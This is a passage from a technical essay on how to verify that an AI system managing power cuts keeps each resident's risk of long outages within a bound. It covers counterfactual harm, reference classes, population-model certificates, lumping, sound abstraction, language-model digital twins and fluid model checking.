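In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the use of counterfactual harm in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". They discuss an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who support that use. In a trial, 49 percent of treated patients and 21 percent of untreated patients recover, and the rates are the same for men and women. The trial alone shows only that the treatment harms between 0 and 21 percent of patients.

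Mueller and Pearl add data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. With their numbers, combining the two sources is enough to establish that the treatment harms no women, but harms 21 percent of men and benefits 49 percent.

| Men | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would refuse it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

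Mueller and Pearl give harm extra weight because of the principle "first do no harm". If harm counts three times as much as benefit, a doctor who does not know a man's preference should not treat him, because treatment harms 21 percent of men and benefits 49 percent, and 3 × 21 is more than 49. Dawid and Senn object that only 21 percent of men would then recover, compared with 49 percent if treated, and they find it hard to see how this could be ethical. The standard rule of choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate always produces the most recoveries possible with the available information. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) similarly argues that when a counterfactual rule and the standard rule differ, more people generally die under the counterfactual one.

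In this example, it is better to ask the men what they would choose and treat only those who want the treatment, which gives a recovery rate of 70 percent. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this result to argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for detecting harm, because an ordinary comparison of recovery rates among men who would refuse the treatment already reveals it. They prove that the two approaches always agree on whether the data show harm if both use the same trial and observational data and take patients' preferences into account.

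Detecting harm is separate from deciding how much it should count. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argue that giving it extra weight can lead to absurd choices. In their example, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of death and one with a 1 in 7 chance. Suppose the player scores each gun by the chance that they would survive with it but die with the other, giving survival with the safer gun half as much credit. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer gun scores ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 and the more dangerous one scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, so the player picks the more dangerous gun.

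Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that, with the same numbers, giving harm extra weight can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14 percent of defendants but causes the rearrest of 12 percent who would otherwise not have been rearrested. A judge might reasonably give more weight to harm that the state inflicts. Koch et al. prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk if people rank combinations of actual and counterfactual outcomes. The preferences can look inconsistent to someone who sees only the actual outcomes.

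This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that doctors should accept fewer recoveries to avoid causing harm. There is also a practical obstacle, because data can in general determine the expected value of a counterfactual preference only if the preference is additive, as Koch and colleagues explain. An additive preference splits into separate terms for each potential outcome, and a preference that gives extra weight to harm usually does not.

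The comparative bound faces a similar objection. In the second row of the farmer's table, the AI system halves the farmer's risk, from 0.02 to 0.01. A sound verifier without further information must still reject it, because the risk of new harm could be as high as 0.01. An operator who finds this unreasonable could limit the increase in each resident's risk instead:

P(Hᵢ(π) > 8) − P(Hᵢ(π₀) > 8) ≤ r.

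An experiment can estimate both terms, and the farmer's case easily meets the limit. But this limit does not count harm that the AI system only moves from one resident to another, for example when it replaces one fair lottery with another.

### Which group a person belongs to

Even the plain risk to one person is hard to test against data. At the end of a month, a resident is either over 8 hours or not, and neither result shows whether the risk was 0.0005 or 0.005. To estimate the probability, someone has to count outcomes among similar people, and the estimate depends on who counts as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

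Suppose Anna lives on a street with overhead lines and a new transformer. All three figures below could be correct.

| Group | Share of residents | Monthly risk of more than 8 hours without power |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 100% | 0.0008 |
| Residents with overhead lines | 10% | 0.004 |
| Residents with overhead lines and a new transformer | 5% | 0.0005 |

Anna's risk is within the limit of 0.001 when calculated from the first or third group, but four times the limit when calculated from the second. The other residents with overhead lines, who have old transformers, have a risk of 0.0075. An operator who reports only the regional figure would hide these differences.

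With complete information, every risk would be 0 or 1, so adding detail about a person does not lead to one true risk somewhere in between. Dawid and Senn argue that predictions have to rest on the information people actually have, and that it is pointless to imagine what they could do with more. The specification for a per-person bound should therefore name the facts that define each person's risk before anyone tests the system. Otherwise, the operator could group people by whichever facts make the system pass.

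Finer groups also contain less data. To show with 95 percent confidence that one street's monthly risk is at most 0.001, the operator would need almost 3,000 months (about 250 years) without a long cut. Counting the street's 50 residents separately would not help, because they lose power together. The operator could instead observe 250 streets for a year, if their cuts are independent and the streets are similar enough to share one risk.

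It is easy to overestimate how similar two groups of patients are. Dawid and Senn describe an arthritis drug trial with two nearly identical parts. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two parts differed noticeably at the start, and even those who took lumiracoxib had different results in each part.

Dawid and Senn think comparisons often carry over to new patients better than absolute figures do. A trial may correctly show that a drug helps, even if recovery rates differ elsewhere. But the plain per-person bound limits an absolute risk. An operator who has tested the AI system in one region might have good evidence that it would also reduce long power cuts in a neighbouring region, but not know whether every resident's risk there would be below 1 in 1,000.

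## When a population model does and does not imply a bound for each person

Suppose that at every hour of the month, 10,000 of the region's 1,000,000 residents, or 1 percent, have no power. The AI system could rotate the cuts through 100 groups of 10,000, an hour at a time. Everyone would then be without power for 7 or 8 hours in the month (7.2 on average), which is within the limit. The system could also leave the same 10,000 residents without power for all 720 hours.

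In both cases, a population model that counts residents with and without power records 990,000 with power and 10,000 without for 720 hours in a row. A verifier that uses only this record must return the same result for both systems. If it passes the rotation, it also passes the system that leaves the same 10,000 people without power all month, so it is unsound. To derive a bound for each person from the counts, the modeller has to add an argument about how the system treats individuals, and every such argument depends on a condition that can fail.

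### Certificates about shares of a population

Some verification tools work entirely with records of this kind. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, study Markov decision processes, which are Markov models whose next state also depends on an action. They treat such a model as a rule that turns this hour's distribution over states into the next hour's. Let μₜ(s) be the expected share of people in state s after t hours. Once the policy is fixed and everyone follows the same transition probabilities,

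μₜ₊₁(s′) = the sum over all s of μₜ(s) × P(s′ | s).

A specification is a set of allowed distributions, such as those in which at most 1 percent of people are without power. The certificate is an inductive invariant, which is a set of distributions that contains the starting distribution, lies inside the allowed set, and has no step leading out of it.

For example, suppose that each hour a household with power loses it with probability 0.001, and a household without power gets it back with probability 0.1. Then

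μₜ₊₁(off) = 0.001 × (1 − μₜ(off)) + 0.9 × μₜ(off) = 0.001 + 0.899 × μₜ(off).

If μₜ(off) is at most 0.01, then μₜ₊₁(off) is at most 0.00999. If every household in a region starts with power, the expected share without power therefore never exceeds 1 percent, and the proof doesn't depend on the number of households. But with these probabilities, 43 percent of cuts last more than 8 hours, and each resident has more than a one-in-four chance of going over the 8-hour limit during the month. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it bounds only the expected share of people without power at any one time, and the limit applies to each person's total hours without power.

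*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the method to requirements on how the shares change over time, for example that the share without power must keep returning to below half a percent. Each basic condition is still an inequality between shares, so the rotation and the permanent cut satisfy the same specifications.

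Some systems do not need a bound for each individual. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a swarm of robots. At least 90 percent must reach a goal, and fewer than 10 percent may be stuck at an obstacle at any step. It does not matter which robots get stuck, and the method avoids building a model with a separate state for each robot.

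Certificates about distributions can give a per-person bound if the modeller makes two changes. The state has to include the hours a person has lost so far, so that μ₇₂₀(over 8 hours) is defined. The certificate also has to hold separately for every kind of starting state. The 2024 method can already prove a property for a set of starting distributions. If that set includes a distribution with all its weight on Mill Street, the limit μ₇₂₀(over 8 hours) ≤ 0.001 applies to a Mill Street resident's risk and not just to an average over streets.

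This works only if the policy treats each person according to that person's own state. Both methods also allow policies that react to the whole distribution. Under such a policy, starting everyone on Mill Street in the calculation would change how the system behaves, so the result would not apply to a Mill Street resident in the real region.

### A cap on everyone's harm together

If harm is never negative, no person's harm can exceed the total. It follows that

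P(Hᵢ > h) ≤ P(H₁ + … + H_N > h) for every person i,

and a cap of 8 person-hours on the region's total would protect everyone. A region of a million people could never meet it.

A more useful total counts hours instead of person-hours. Let D be the number of hours in the month when anyone is without power. Each resident's hours without power are among these hours, so Hᵢ ≤ D for everyone. The hourly counts are enough to calculate D. If the system makes all its cuts within the same 8 hours, D is 8 and nobody can exceed the limit, however many people lose power. In the opening example D is 720, so this bound gives no protection.

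A sound verifier cannot prove a bound below D hours for each resident from the hourly counts alone. The counts are consistent with a particular resident, Anna, having been without power whenever anyone was, for a total of exactly D hours.

The verifier can compute a tighter bound if the model keeps a separate count for each street. Anna's hours without power then cannot exceed the number of hours when anyone on her street had no power. Since streets lose power as a whole, this figure is exact for anyone who stays at home, and the model needs only 20,000 counts. For someone who moves during the month, the sum of the figures for both streets is a sound bound but may be too high.

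The argument fails if harm can be negative. Suppose the operator subtracts an hour from a resident's total for every hour of free battery supply. A regional total of 8 hours could then be the sum of 20 hours for one resident and −12 for another.

### Exchangeable people

People are exchangeable if swapping their labels changes no probability in the model. Swapping Anna and Ben turns the event "Anna goes over 8 hours" into "Ben goes over 8 hours", so the two events must have the same probability. The same is true of every pair, which means that everyone's risk equals the average. If K is the number of people who go over the limit,

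P(Hᵢ > h) = E[K]/N for every person i,

where E[K] is the expected value of K. A marginal guarantee then covers each person, which is why cutting off a random 1,000 residents each month met the per-person bound in the earlier tables.

The hourly counts do not determine E[K], however. There are many ways to keep 10,000 residents without power at every hour.

| How the system chooses the 10,000 | Share of residents over 8 hours | Risk to each resident |
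|---|---|---|
| A rota in random order | 0 | 0 |
| One lottery for the whole month | 1% | 0.01 |
| A new lottery every hour | about 30% | about 0.30 |
| A fixed list | 1% | 1 for those on the list, 0 for everyone else |

With the random rota and both lotteries, residents are exchangeable and each has a 1 percent chance of being without power at any given hour. The three systems carry different risks because they distribute the lost hours among residents in different patterns. Counting residents by the hours they have lost so far would distinguish these three systems from one another but, as before, would not distinguish the monthly lottery from the fixed list.

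Exchangeability also has to hold given everything that is already settled when the month begins. Suppose the system draws 1,000 residents by lottery on 1 January and leaves them without power for 9 hours in every month of the year. Before the draw, each resident's risk for January is 0.001 and the bound holds. By the start of February the draw is already settled, so those 1,000 residents face a risk of 1 for that month and the bound fails for them.

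Population data cannot show that people are exchangeable. In any model where the system treats people unequally, shuffling all the names at random before the first hour makes people exchangeable but leaves the probability of every count unchanged. The evidence must therefore come from elsewhere. For example, an auditor could prove from the policy's code that it chooses streets for planned cuts only by a fair lottery. That would not be enough if some lines fail more often than others, because the lottery does not equalise faults.

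### Merging states

Modellers often rely on something weaker than full exchangeability, called lumping, in which they merge states of a Markov model into classes and track only the class. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) explains that lumping is attractive because the full model has δᴺ configurations if each of N people can be in any of δ states.

*A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) collects the conditions under which lumping gives correct results. The most common condition, ordinary lumpability, requires any two configurations in the same class to have the same total rate of moving into every other class. The smaller model is then still a Markov model and gives each class the right probability.

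The condition can hold or fail in a small model of opinions. Three people each hold one of two opinions, black or white. At every step, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. If all three are neighbours of one another, the eight configurations merge into four classes, for zero, one, two or three black opinions. From any configuration with two black opinions, the number of black opinions rises, falls or stays the same with probability 1/3 each.

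If the three people are instead in a row, the two at the ends are neighbours only of the person in the middle. When the white opinion is in the middle, the number of black opinions falls with probability 2/3, because the person at either end would copy the white opinion. When the white opinion is at one end, the probability is only 1/6. The number of black opinions therefore no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) points out that this is the usual situation, since merging people by their attributes ignores differences in how they are connected. According to *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012), the modeller must keep the individual level if there is no symmetry between people.

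Even a correct lumping preserves only the distinctions between its classes. If a class contains some configurations in which Anna has power and others in which she does not, the smaller model does not determine her risk. It does if the lumping merges only configurations that agree on Anna's own state, including the hours she has lost. Anna then goes over 8 hours exactly when the model ends in a class where she has lost more than 8. Ordinary lumpability gives every class the right probability, so adding up the probabilities of those classes gives her risk correctly.

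Everyone else can still be reduced to counts if they are exchangeable, which is the idea behind the tagged-person method. But suppose Anna's neighbour has a heat pump that can overload the transformer they share. Anna's chance of a cut in the next hour then depends on whether that neighbour currently has power, but not on whether a household across town does. The two households are not exchangeable, so a model that counts them together may give the wrong figure for Anna.

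Another condition, exact lumpability, concerns the rates into each configuration instead of the rates out of it. Romanello and colleagues explain that when it holds, configurations in the same class are equally likely in the long run. *Markov chain aggregation and its applications to combinatorial reaction networks* (2013) proves that if a chain starts with the right proportions inside each class, the probability of any single configuration is the probability of its class multiplied by a fixed share. Results like these let a modeller go from "10,000 residents have no power" to "Anna has no power with probability 0.01". But that probability is for a single hour, and as the lotteries in the table show, a chance of 0.01 at every hour is compatible with a monthly risk of 0.01 or 0.30.

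### A hidden minority in a uniform class

Modellers more often merge people because they look alike than because anyone has proved that they are. Suppose a model treats 100,000 residents with overhead lines as a single class, but 1,000 of them depend on a faulty transformer and have a 0.05 risk of going over the limit each month. The other 99,000 have a risk of 0.0004. On average, about 90 people go over the limit each month, so the class has an average risk of about 0.0009. The model passes because this is below the permitted risk of 0.001, although 1,000 people face 50 times that risk.

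More generally, if a class has average risk a, a fraction f of its members could each have a risk as high as a/f, up to a maximum of 1. To rule out a single hidden person with a risk above r in a class of n people, the average risk must be at most r/n. For the residents with overhead lines, that limit is 1 in 100 million.

An operator can't detect the faulty transformer from monthly totals, but can from records that follow each resident from month to month. If everyone in the class had a risk of 0.0009, independently each month, only about 5 of the 100,000 residents would go over the limit twice or more in a year. With the hidden minority, about 120 would. An operator who sees far more repeat cases than a uniform class would produce knows that the class needs splitting. This check works only if people stay at risk long enough to go over the limit twice, and it is much weaker for a minority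 of 10.

Small differences within a class are tolerable if the modeller can limit them. Suppose that, in each hour, the probabilities for any configuration differ from those of its class by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Like errors in the world model itself, these differences can add up, to at most nε over n hours, so ε must be below about 1.4 in a million to keep them within the monthly allowance. For a limit as low as 1 in 1,000, people's surroundings would have to be almost identical. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) uses local symmetries to look for suitable classes in models without full symmetry.

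### Sound abstraction

A coarse model can also protect people who differ greatly, provided that it errs on the side of caution for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction using the detailed model's dynamics f, the coarse model's dynamics g, and a relation a that links each detailed state to the coarse states that can represent it. The condition is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

read from left to right. Taking a step in the detailed model and then simplifying must never give a result that is impossible when one simplifies first and then takes a step in the coarse model. Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind world models that people can verify against the laws of physics, but the condition suits a model of residents just as well.

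For a per-person bound, the relation a must cover every resident and record whether that resident is over the limit. Anything that can happen to a resident in the detailed model can then also happen in the coarse one. This holds for one step by definition, and for the whole month by repeating the argument. So the highest risk the coarse model allows is at least as high as any resident's true risk.

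For example, a coarse model could represent a resident only by the number of cuts so far: zero, one, two, or three and more. It relies on two facts about the detailed model:

- No cut lasts longer than 4 hours.
- In any hour, whatever has happened so far, no resident's chance of a new cut is above 0.00025.

A resident therefore needs at least three cuts to go over the limit. The chance of three or more cuts in 720 hours is at most about 0.00085. This four-state model establishes the bound for all 1,000,000 residents, even though many of them have much safer lines than the model assumes.

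The second fact has to be a maximum. If 0.00025 were only the regional average, one street could have a chance of 0.001 an hour. With 4-hour cuts, its residents would have a monthly risk of roughly 0.035, about 35 times the limit. The maximum also has to hold "whatever has happened so far", because if a policy tends to cut off the same streets repeatedly, a second or third cut is more likely than a first.

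A sound abstraction may lead us to reject a safe policy. If even one street has a chance of 0.0004 an hour, the coarse model has to use that figure for everyone and gives a risk of about 0.003. The modeller can give that street its own coarse model, but only if they know which street it is.

### Evidence from simulated people

A world model needs predictions about human behaviour, and language models are one possible source. Researchers have tested them by giving a model information about a real survey respondent, having it answer new questions as that person, and comparing its answers with the person's own. They call these simulations digital twins.

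In the largest test with new questions, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with the participant's responses on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. These digital twins scored 0.748, only slightly more than the 0.734 scored by the same model with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

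A prediction can score well on such a measure by being close to the average answer. To separate the two levels, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) subtracted each question's average human answer from both the prediction and the person's real answer, then measured how well the remaining differences matched. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) made a similar correction in 12 experiments by subtracting the average for each experimental condition. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographic characteristics.

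| Test | Fit to the population | Fit to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, 133 questions | Correlation of 0.77 between predicted and real average answers | Predictions explain 4.4% of the variation in personal differences |
| Wang and colleagues, an experiment on the framing of choices | Standardised effect of 0.94, compared with 0.76 in people | Correlation of 0.003 |
| Chen and colleagues, US social attitudes | Distance between distributions of 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 means identical | At most 58.9% of answers correct, the same as the lookup table |
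| Peng and colleagues, 164 outcomes | Averages differ by 0.35 standard deviations | Average correlation of 0.20 |

The framing experiment is most like the example of rotating power cuts. The twins reproduced the average effect of rewording a choice fairly well, but they contained almost no information about which people in the same condition would respond more strongly than others. Wang and colleagues note that randomly reassigning a set of simulated answers to different people would not change the overall result. For the same reason, we cannot tell from counts who has lost power.

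People's answers are partly random, so no model could predict them perfectly, but randomness explains only some of the language model's error. In one of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 percent of the variation in personal differences was stable, and the model's predictions explained about 5 percent. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

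Improving a model's fit to the population can also worsen its fit to individuals, and vice versa. Ahn and colleagues looked at a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, which makes the simulated population look more realistic, but the predictions explained less than half as much of how particular people differed on particular questions. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), more information about each person made individual predictions on an immigration question more accurate but moved the overall distribution further from the real one. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports similar trade-offs for attitudes to vaccines and concludes that researchers have to validate each level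 separately.

Some results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions. The best combination of model and method reached an average correlation of 0.59 with the real answers, three times the figure Peng and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a person's other answers predict answers about work, family and household equipment better than they predict reactions to a new experiment. Newer models help somewhat. In a study of political attitudes, Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. But even a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation between people unexplained.

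Language models can also make groups look more uniform than they are. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in answers simulated by language models. A modeller who used such simulations to sort people into classes would see little variation within each class and might wrongly conclude that the classes were safe to merge.

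In the power cut example, errors of this kind could decide whether the bound holds. Suppose the AI system can disconnect single homes and asks all households to turn down their heating three times a month. After each request, it cuts power for 3 hours to the homes that do not respond. A simulation correctly predicts that 10 percent will not respond to each request, but treats each household's responses as independent. In the simulation, a resident therefore fails to respond all three times, and loses 9 hours of power, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, which is exactly the limit. If the same 10 percent fail to respond each time, perhaps because they have medical equipment or cannot read the messages, 100,000 residents go over the limit every month, even though the simulation's response rate matches the region's at every request.

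## Following one person through a population model

A model can follow one resident, called the tagged person, and reduce the other 999,999 to counts. The counts record what matters about the crowd, such as how many homes are waiting for repair, while the tagged person's state includes the hours they have lost. *Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012) turned this idea into a fast way to calculate the risk to one member of a large population. The method is called "fluid" because it treats the counts as smoothly changing quantities instead of whole numbers.

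### From counts to one person's risk

The calculation has five steps:

1. Count the people in each state, such as with power ("on") or without ("off").
2. Write the transition rules. Each rule lists the moves people make, such as one person going from on to off, and how often this happens across the whole population.
3. Divide the counts by N and let N grow. Random fluctuations become small relative to the population, and the fraction of people in each state follows a differential equation.
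4. Give the tagged person a share of each rule. If a rule moves one person from on to off and X people are on, each of them makes that move at 1/X of the rule's total rate. Taking X from the solution of the differential equation gives rates that depend only on time.
5. Make the harmful state absorbing, so that the tagged person can't leave it, and calculate the probability that they are in it at the end of the month.

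Two theorems justify replacing the rest of the population with an equation. Over any fixed period, the chance that the actual fractions ever differ from the equation's solution by more than a given amount tends to zero as N grows. The chance that the tagged person ever behaves differently in the full model than in the simplified one also tends to zero.

### Rotating cuts in a small model

Suppose each fault leaves the grid unable to supply one resident until someone repairs the fault, and the AI system can move the power cut from one resident to another. For simplicity, every resident lives alone and can be disconnected separately. X_on and X_off are the numbers of residents with and without power.

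| Rule | Moves | Total rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | one person on → off | 0.00008 × X_on |
| Repair | one person off → on | 0.1 × X_off |
| Rotation | one person off → on and another on → off | 0.9 × X_off |

If x is the fraction of residents without power, the limiting equation is

dx/dt = 0.00008 × (1 − x) − 0.1x.

If everyone has power when the month begins, the solution is very close to x(t) = 0.0008 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)). About 730 residents are without power after a day, and about 800 from the third day on.

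The tagged resident moves at these rates:

- on → off: 0.00008 + 0.9x/(1 − x) per hour
- off → on: 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 per hour.

Their state also records the hours lost so far. When the total passes 8, they enter the absorbing state "over the limit".

The tagged resident's rate of losing power rises from 0.00008 to about 0.0008 per hour as more people are without power and there are more cuts to distribute among residents. Over the month, the resident can expect about 0.56 cuts, each lasting one hour on average.

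| Number of cuts | Probability of that number | Chance that they total over 8 hours | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.0003 | 0.00011 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.0030 | 0.00027 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.0138 | 0.00023 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.0424 | 0.00010 |
| 5 or more | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

The contributions add up to about 0.00074, which is within the limit of 0.001.

The result depends on the tagged resident's starting state. Suppose 800 residents are without power when the month begins. Someone who starts with power has a risk of about 0.00076, but someone who starts without it has a risk of about 0.0035, which exceeds the bound. A verifier therefore has to repeat the calculation for every possible starting state.

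### Why the model must keep the moves

Rotation does not appear in the equation for x, because it reconnects one person for each person it cuts off. If the AI system stopped rotating cuts, the number of people without power would follow the same curve. But the tagged resident would have only 0.057 cuts a month on average, lasting 10 hours each. Their risk would be 0.025, about 34 times as high as with rotation.

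Net changes in the counts are the same for rotating and permanent cuts, as the hourly counts were in the earlier example, so a modeller who records only net changes cannot calculate the risk. Bortolussi and Hillston avoid this problem by writing each rule as a list of moves and calculating the change in the counts from that list.

Knowing the moves is still not enough if the system favours some people over others. Suppose the AI system alternates the cuts hourly between two fixed groups of 800 residents. Every hour, 800 people lose power and 800 regain it, but each of these 1,600 residents is without power for about 360 hours in the month. A tagged-person model that spread the same moves across the whole region would give everyone a small risk. Step 4 assumes that everyone in the same state is equally likely to make the next move, so the modeller needs either evidence that this is true or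 separate states for people whom the system treats differently.

### How accurate the method is in experiments

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the method on a computer network in which clients send requests to servers and give up if they wait too long. They calculated the chance that one client would time out within a given period, and the chance that it would do so before ever being served. For comparison, they simulated the full model 10,000 times, with two clients for every server.

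Their graphs show close agreement in systems of 15 and 150 machines, but they do not give numerical errors. The fluid calculation took about 200 milliseconds regardless of system size, which was about 100 times faster than simulation with 15 machines and 1,000 times faster with 150.

Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017), in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, measured the errors in a model of a worm spreading between computers. They calculated the chance that a particular computer would go a set time without catching the worm from another computer and then catch it.

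| Number of computers | Largest error over time | Error at the end | Speed relative to simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 338 times faster |
| 50 | 0.0121 | 0.0120 | 380 times faster |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 478 times faster |
| 500 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | 585 times faster |

The errors shrink as the network grows, but the largest error is still about four times the risk that the power-cut limit allows. Some of that error may come from the simulations. The probability was about 0.25 by the end, and an estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.004. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method is accurate to within 0.001 in the larger networks.

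Small probabilities are even harder to calculate accurately. *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (Bortolussi and Lanciani, 2015) calculated the chance that a person in a disease model would catch the disease again within 5 time units of recovering. With 1,000 people, the average relative error was 1.2 percent, but the largest was 78 percent. With 250 people, the largest was 645 percent. These largest errors came at the very start, when the true probability was close to zero. Simulation is also unreliable for such small probabilities, since 10,000 runs would include only about 10 cases of an event with probability 0.001.

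### Single cuts and running totals

Bortolussi and Lanciani's method covers requirements about how long something lasts by giving the tagged person a clock that certain moves reset. If the region limited the length of a single power cut instead of the monthly total, the clock would reset whenever the tagged resident lost power.

In the small model, a cut passes 8 hours with probability e^(−8), because a resident who is off regains power at a rate of 1 per hour. Write a(t) for the tagged resident's rate of losing power at time t, and p_on(t) for the probability that they have power and have not yet had a long cut. The probability of being over the limit then grows at the rate

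dp_over/dt = a(t − 8) × p_on(t − 8) × e^(−8).

This is a delay differential equation because what happens now depends on how many cuts began 8 hours ago. It gives a monthly risk of about 0.00019, about a quarter of the risk of losing more than 8 hours in total.

A resettable clock cannot keep the monthly total, because the total has to pause when power returns and continue at the next cut. *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2015) extends the fluid method to rewards, which are values a person collects while in certain states or when making certain moves. Its example is a bike-sharing scheme with 300 members and 100 bikes, in which a member who repeatedly fails to find a bike or a parking slot may stop using the scheme. For the power cuts, a reward of 1 for each hour without power would add up to the hours lost.

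However, checks on rewards usually concern the expected total, which is not enough to check the per-person bound. In the small model, the tagged resident loses an average of 0.57 hours a month with or without rotation, but the risk of losing more than 8 hours is 0.00074 with rotation and 0.025 without it. The tagged person's state therefore still needs to include the hours lost for the verifier to check the bound.

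This is easiest in a model with hourly steps. Latella, Loreti and Massink (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, developed a version of the method in which everyone moves at the same time. If μₜ lists the fractions of people in each state after t hours and K(μₜ) contains one person's transition probabilities, then

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ × K(μₜ).

The tagged person moves according to the same K(μₜ). Latella and colleagues took between 3 and 86 seconds to check properties exactly in a network of just eight computers, but the running time of their fluid version does not depend on population size.

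An hourly model can also handle an AI system that spares people who are close to the limit. A resident can be on or off with 0 to 8 hours lost, or over the limit, which makes 19 states. The model only has to track the fraction of residents in each state, not a running total for each resident.

However, the theorems behind the continuous-time method require rates that change gradually with the fractions. They do not apply if the system starts rotating cuts only when more than 800 residents are off, because the rates then jump at the level where the small model settles.

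### The error in a finite population

A sound verifier must never underestimate a risk, but the fluid method can err in either direction. Bortolussi and Hillston prove that, for almost every limit, if the population is large enough, the fluid and full models agree on whether the limit is met. The proof does not give the size needed. It also excludes the case where the fluid model's risk exactly equals the limit. With a limit of 0.001, the true risk could then approach 0.001 from above as the population grows, and exceed it in every finite population.

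To turn the result into a certificate, the verifier needs an explicit error term e:

(risk from the fluid model) + e ≤ r.

In the small model, e can be at most 0.00026. Bortolussi and Hillston call the available error bounds "very loose" and note that the bounds depend on the length of the period. Bortolussi and Lanciani bound the error by the probability that the tagged person's paths in the full and simplified models ever differ. They show that this probability tends to zero but do not calculate it.

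We can calculate such a bound for the small model. The two paths start together, and the chance that they separate in any hour is at most the difference between their rates. With 1,000,000 residents, the number without power typically differs from 800 by about 28, the square root of 800. This changes the tagged resident's rate of losing power by about 0.9 × 28/1,000,000, or 0.000025 per hour. Over 720 hours, these differences add up to about 0.018, which bounds the chance that the paths separate in that time.

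The verifier can therefore guarantee only that the tagged resident's risk is at most about 0.019, or 19 times the limit. The region would need about 5 billion residents for this argument to bring the error term down to 0.00026.

The true error is probably below one in a million. The number of people off is above 800 in some hours and below it in others, and the effects on the tagged resident mostly cancel out. The bound instead adds up every difference as if it increased the risk. A tighter proof would have to account for the cancellation.

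Bortolussi and colleagues instead correct the estimate by including the size of the fluctuations. In their network of 20 computers, this reduced the largest error from 0.016 to 0.009. In the network of 100, the largest error rose slightly, from 0.0045 to 0.0056, although a difference this small could be sampling noise. The corrected estimate can still be wrong, so it cannot replace the error term.

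The fluid method is therefore more useful for choosing a policy than for certifying one. An operator could compare thousands of rotation schemes in minutes, reject those that give a tagged resident a risk far above the limit, and then check the few that remain with a sound verification method.

### Classes, neighbours and storms

If people follow different rules, the modeller can divide them into classes, such as residents with overhead lines and residents with underground cables, and give each class its own states. All the classes contribute to the differential equation, and the verifier follows one tagged person for each combination of class and starting state.

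The theorems assume that each class grows in proportion to the population, so they guarantee little about a class of 10 people. If those 10 share a transformer, usually none of them is without power and occasionally all are. An equation that predicts an average of 0.008 people without power describes neither situation. The modeller can instead keep the exact state of the 10 people and use the fluid equation for everyone else.

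A nearly empty state can produce unrealistic rates even in a large class. Suppose 200 repair crews can always work at full speed, however few people are without power. Each person's reconnection rate is then the crews' total rate divided by the number of people without power. In the limit, if only one person is without power, that person regains it instantly, although a real repair takes hours. Bortolussi and Hillston exclude rates that grow without limit in this way. In their client–server model, a client cannot receive replies faster than it can accept them.

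The fluid limit can also miss strong ties between particular people. Bortolussi and Hillston's theorem extends to a small group of tagged people, but in the limit they move independently of one another. In the earlier example of a disabled resident who can go to a carer's home, the limit would give a 0.000009 chance that both are without power in a given hour, even if the system always cut them off together and the true chance was 0.003.

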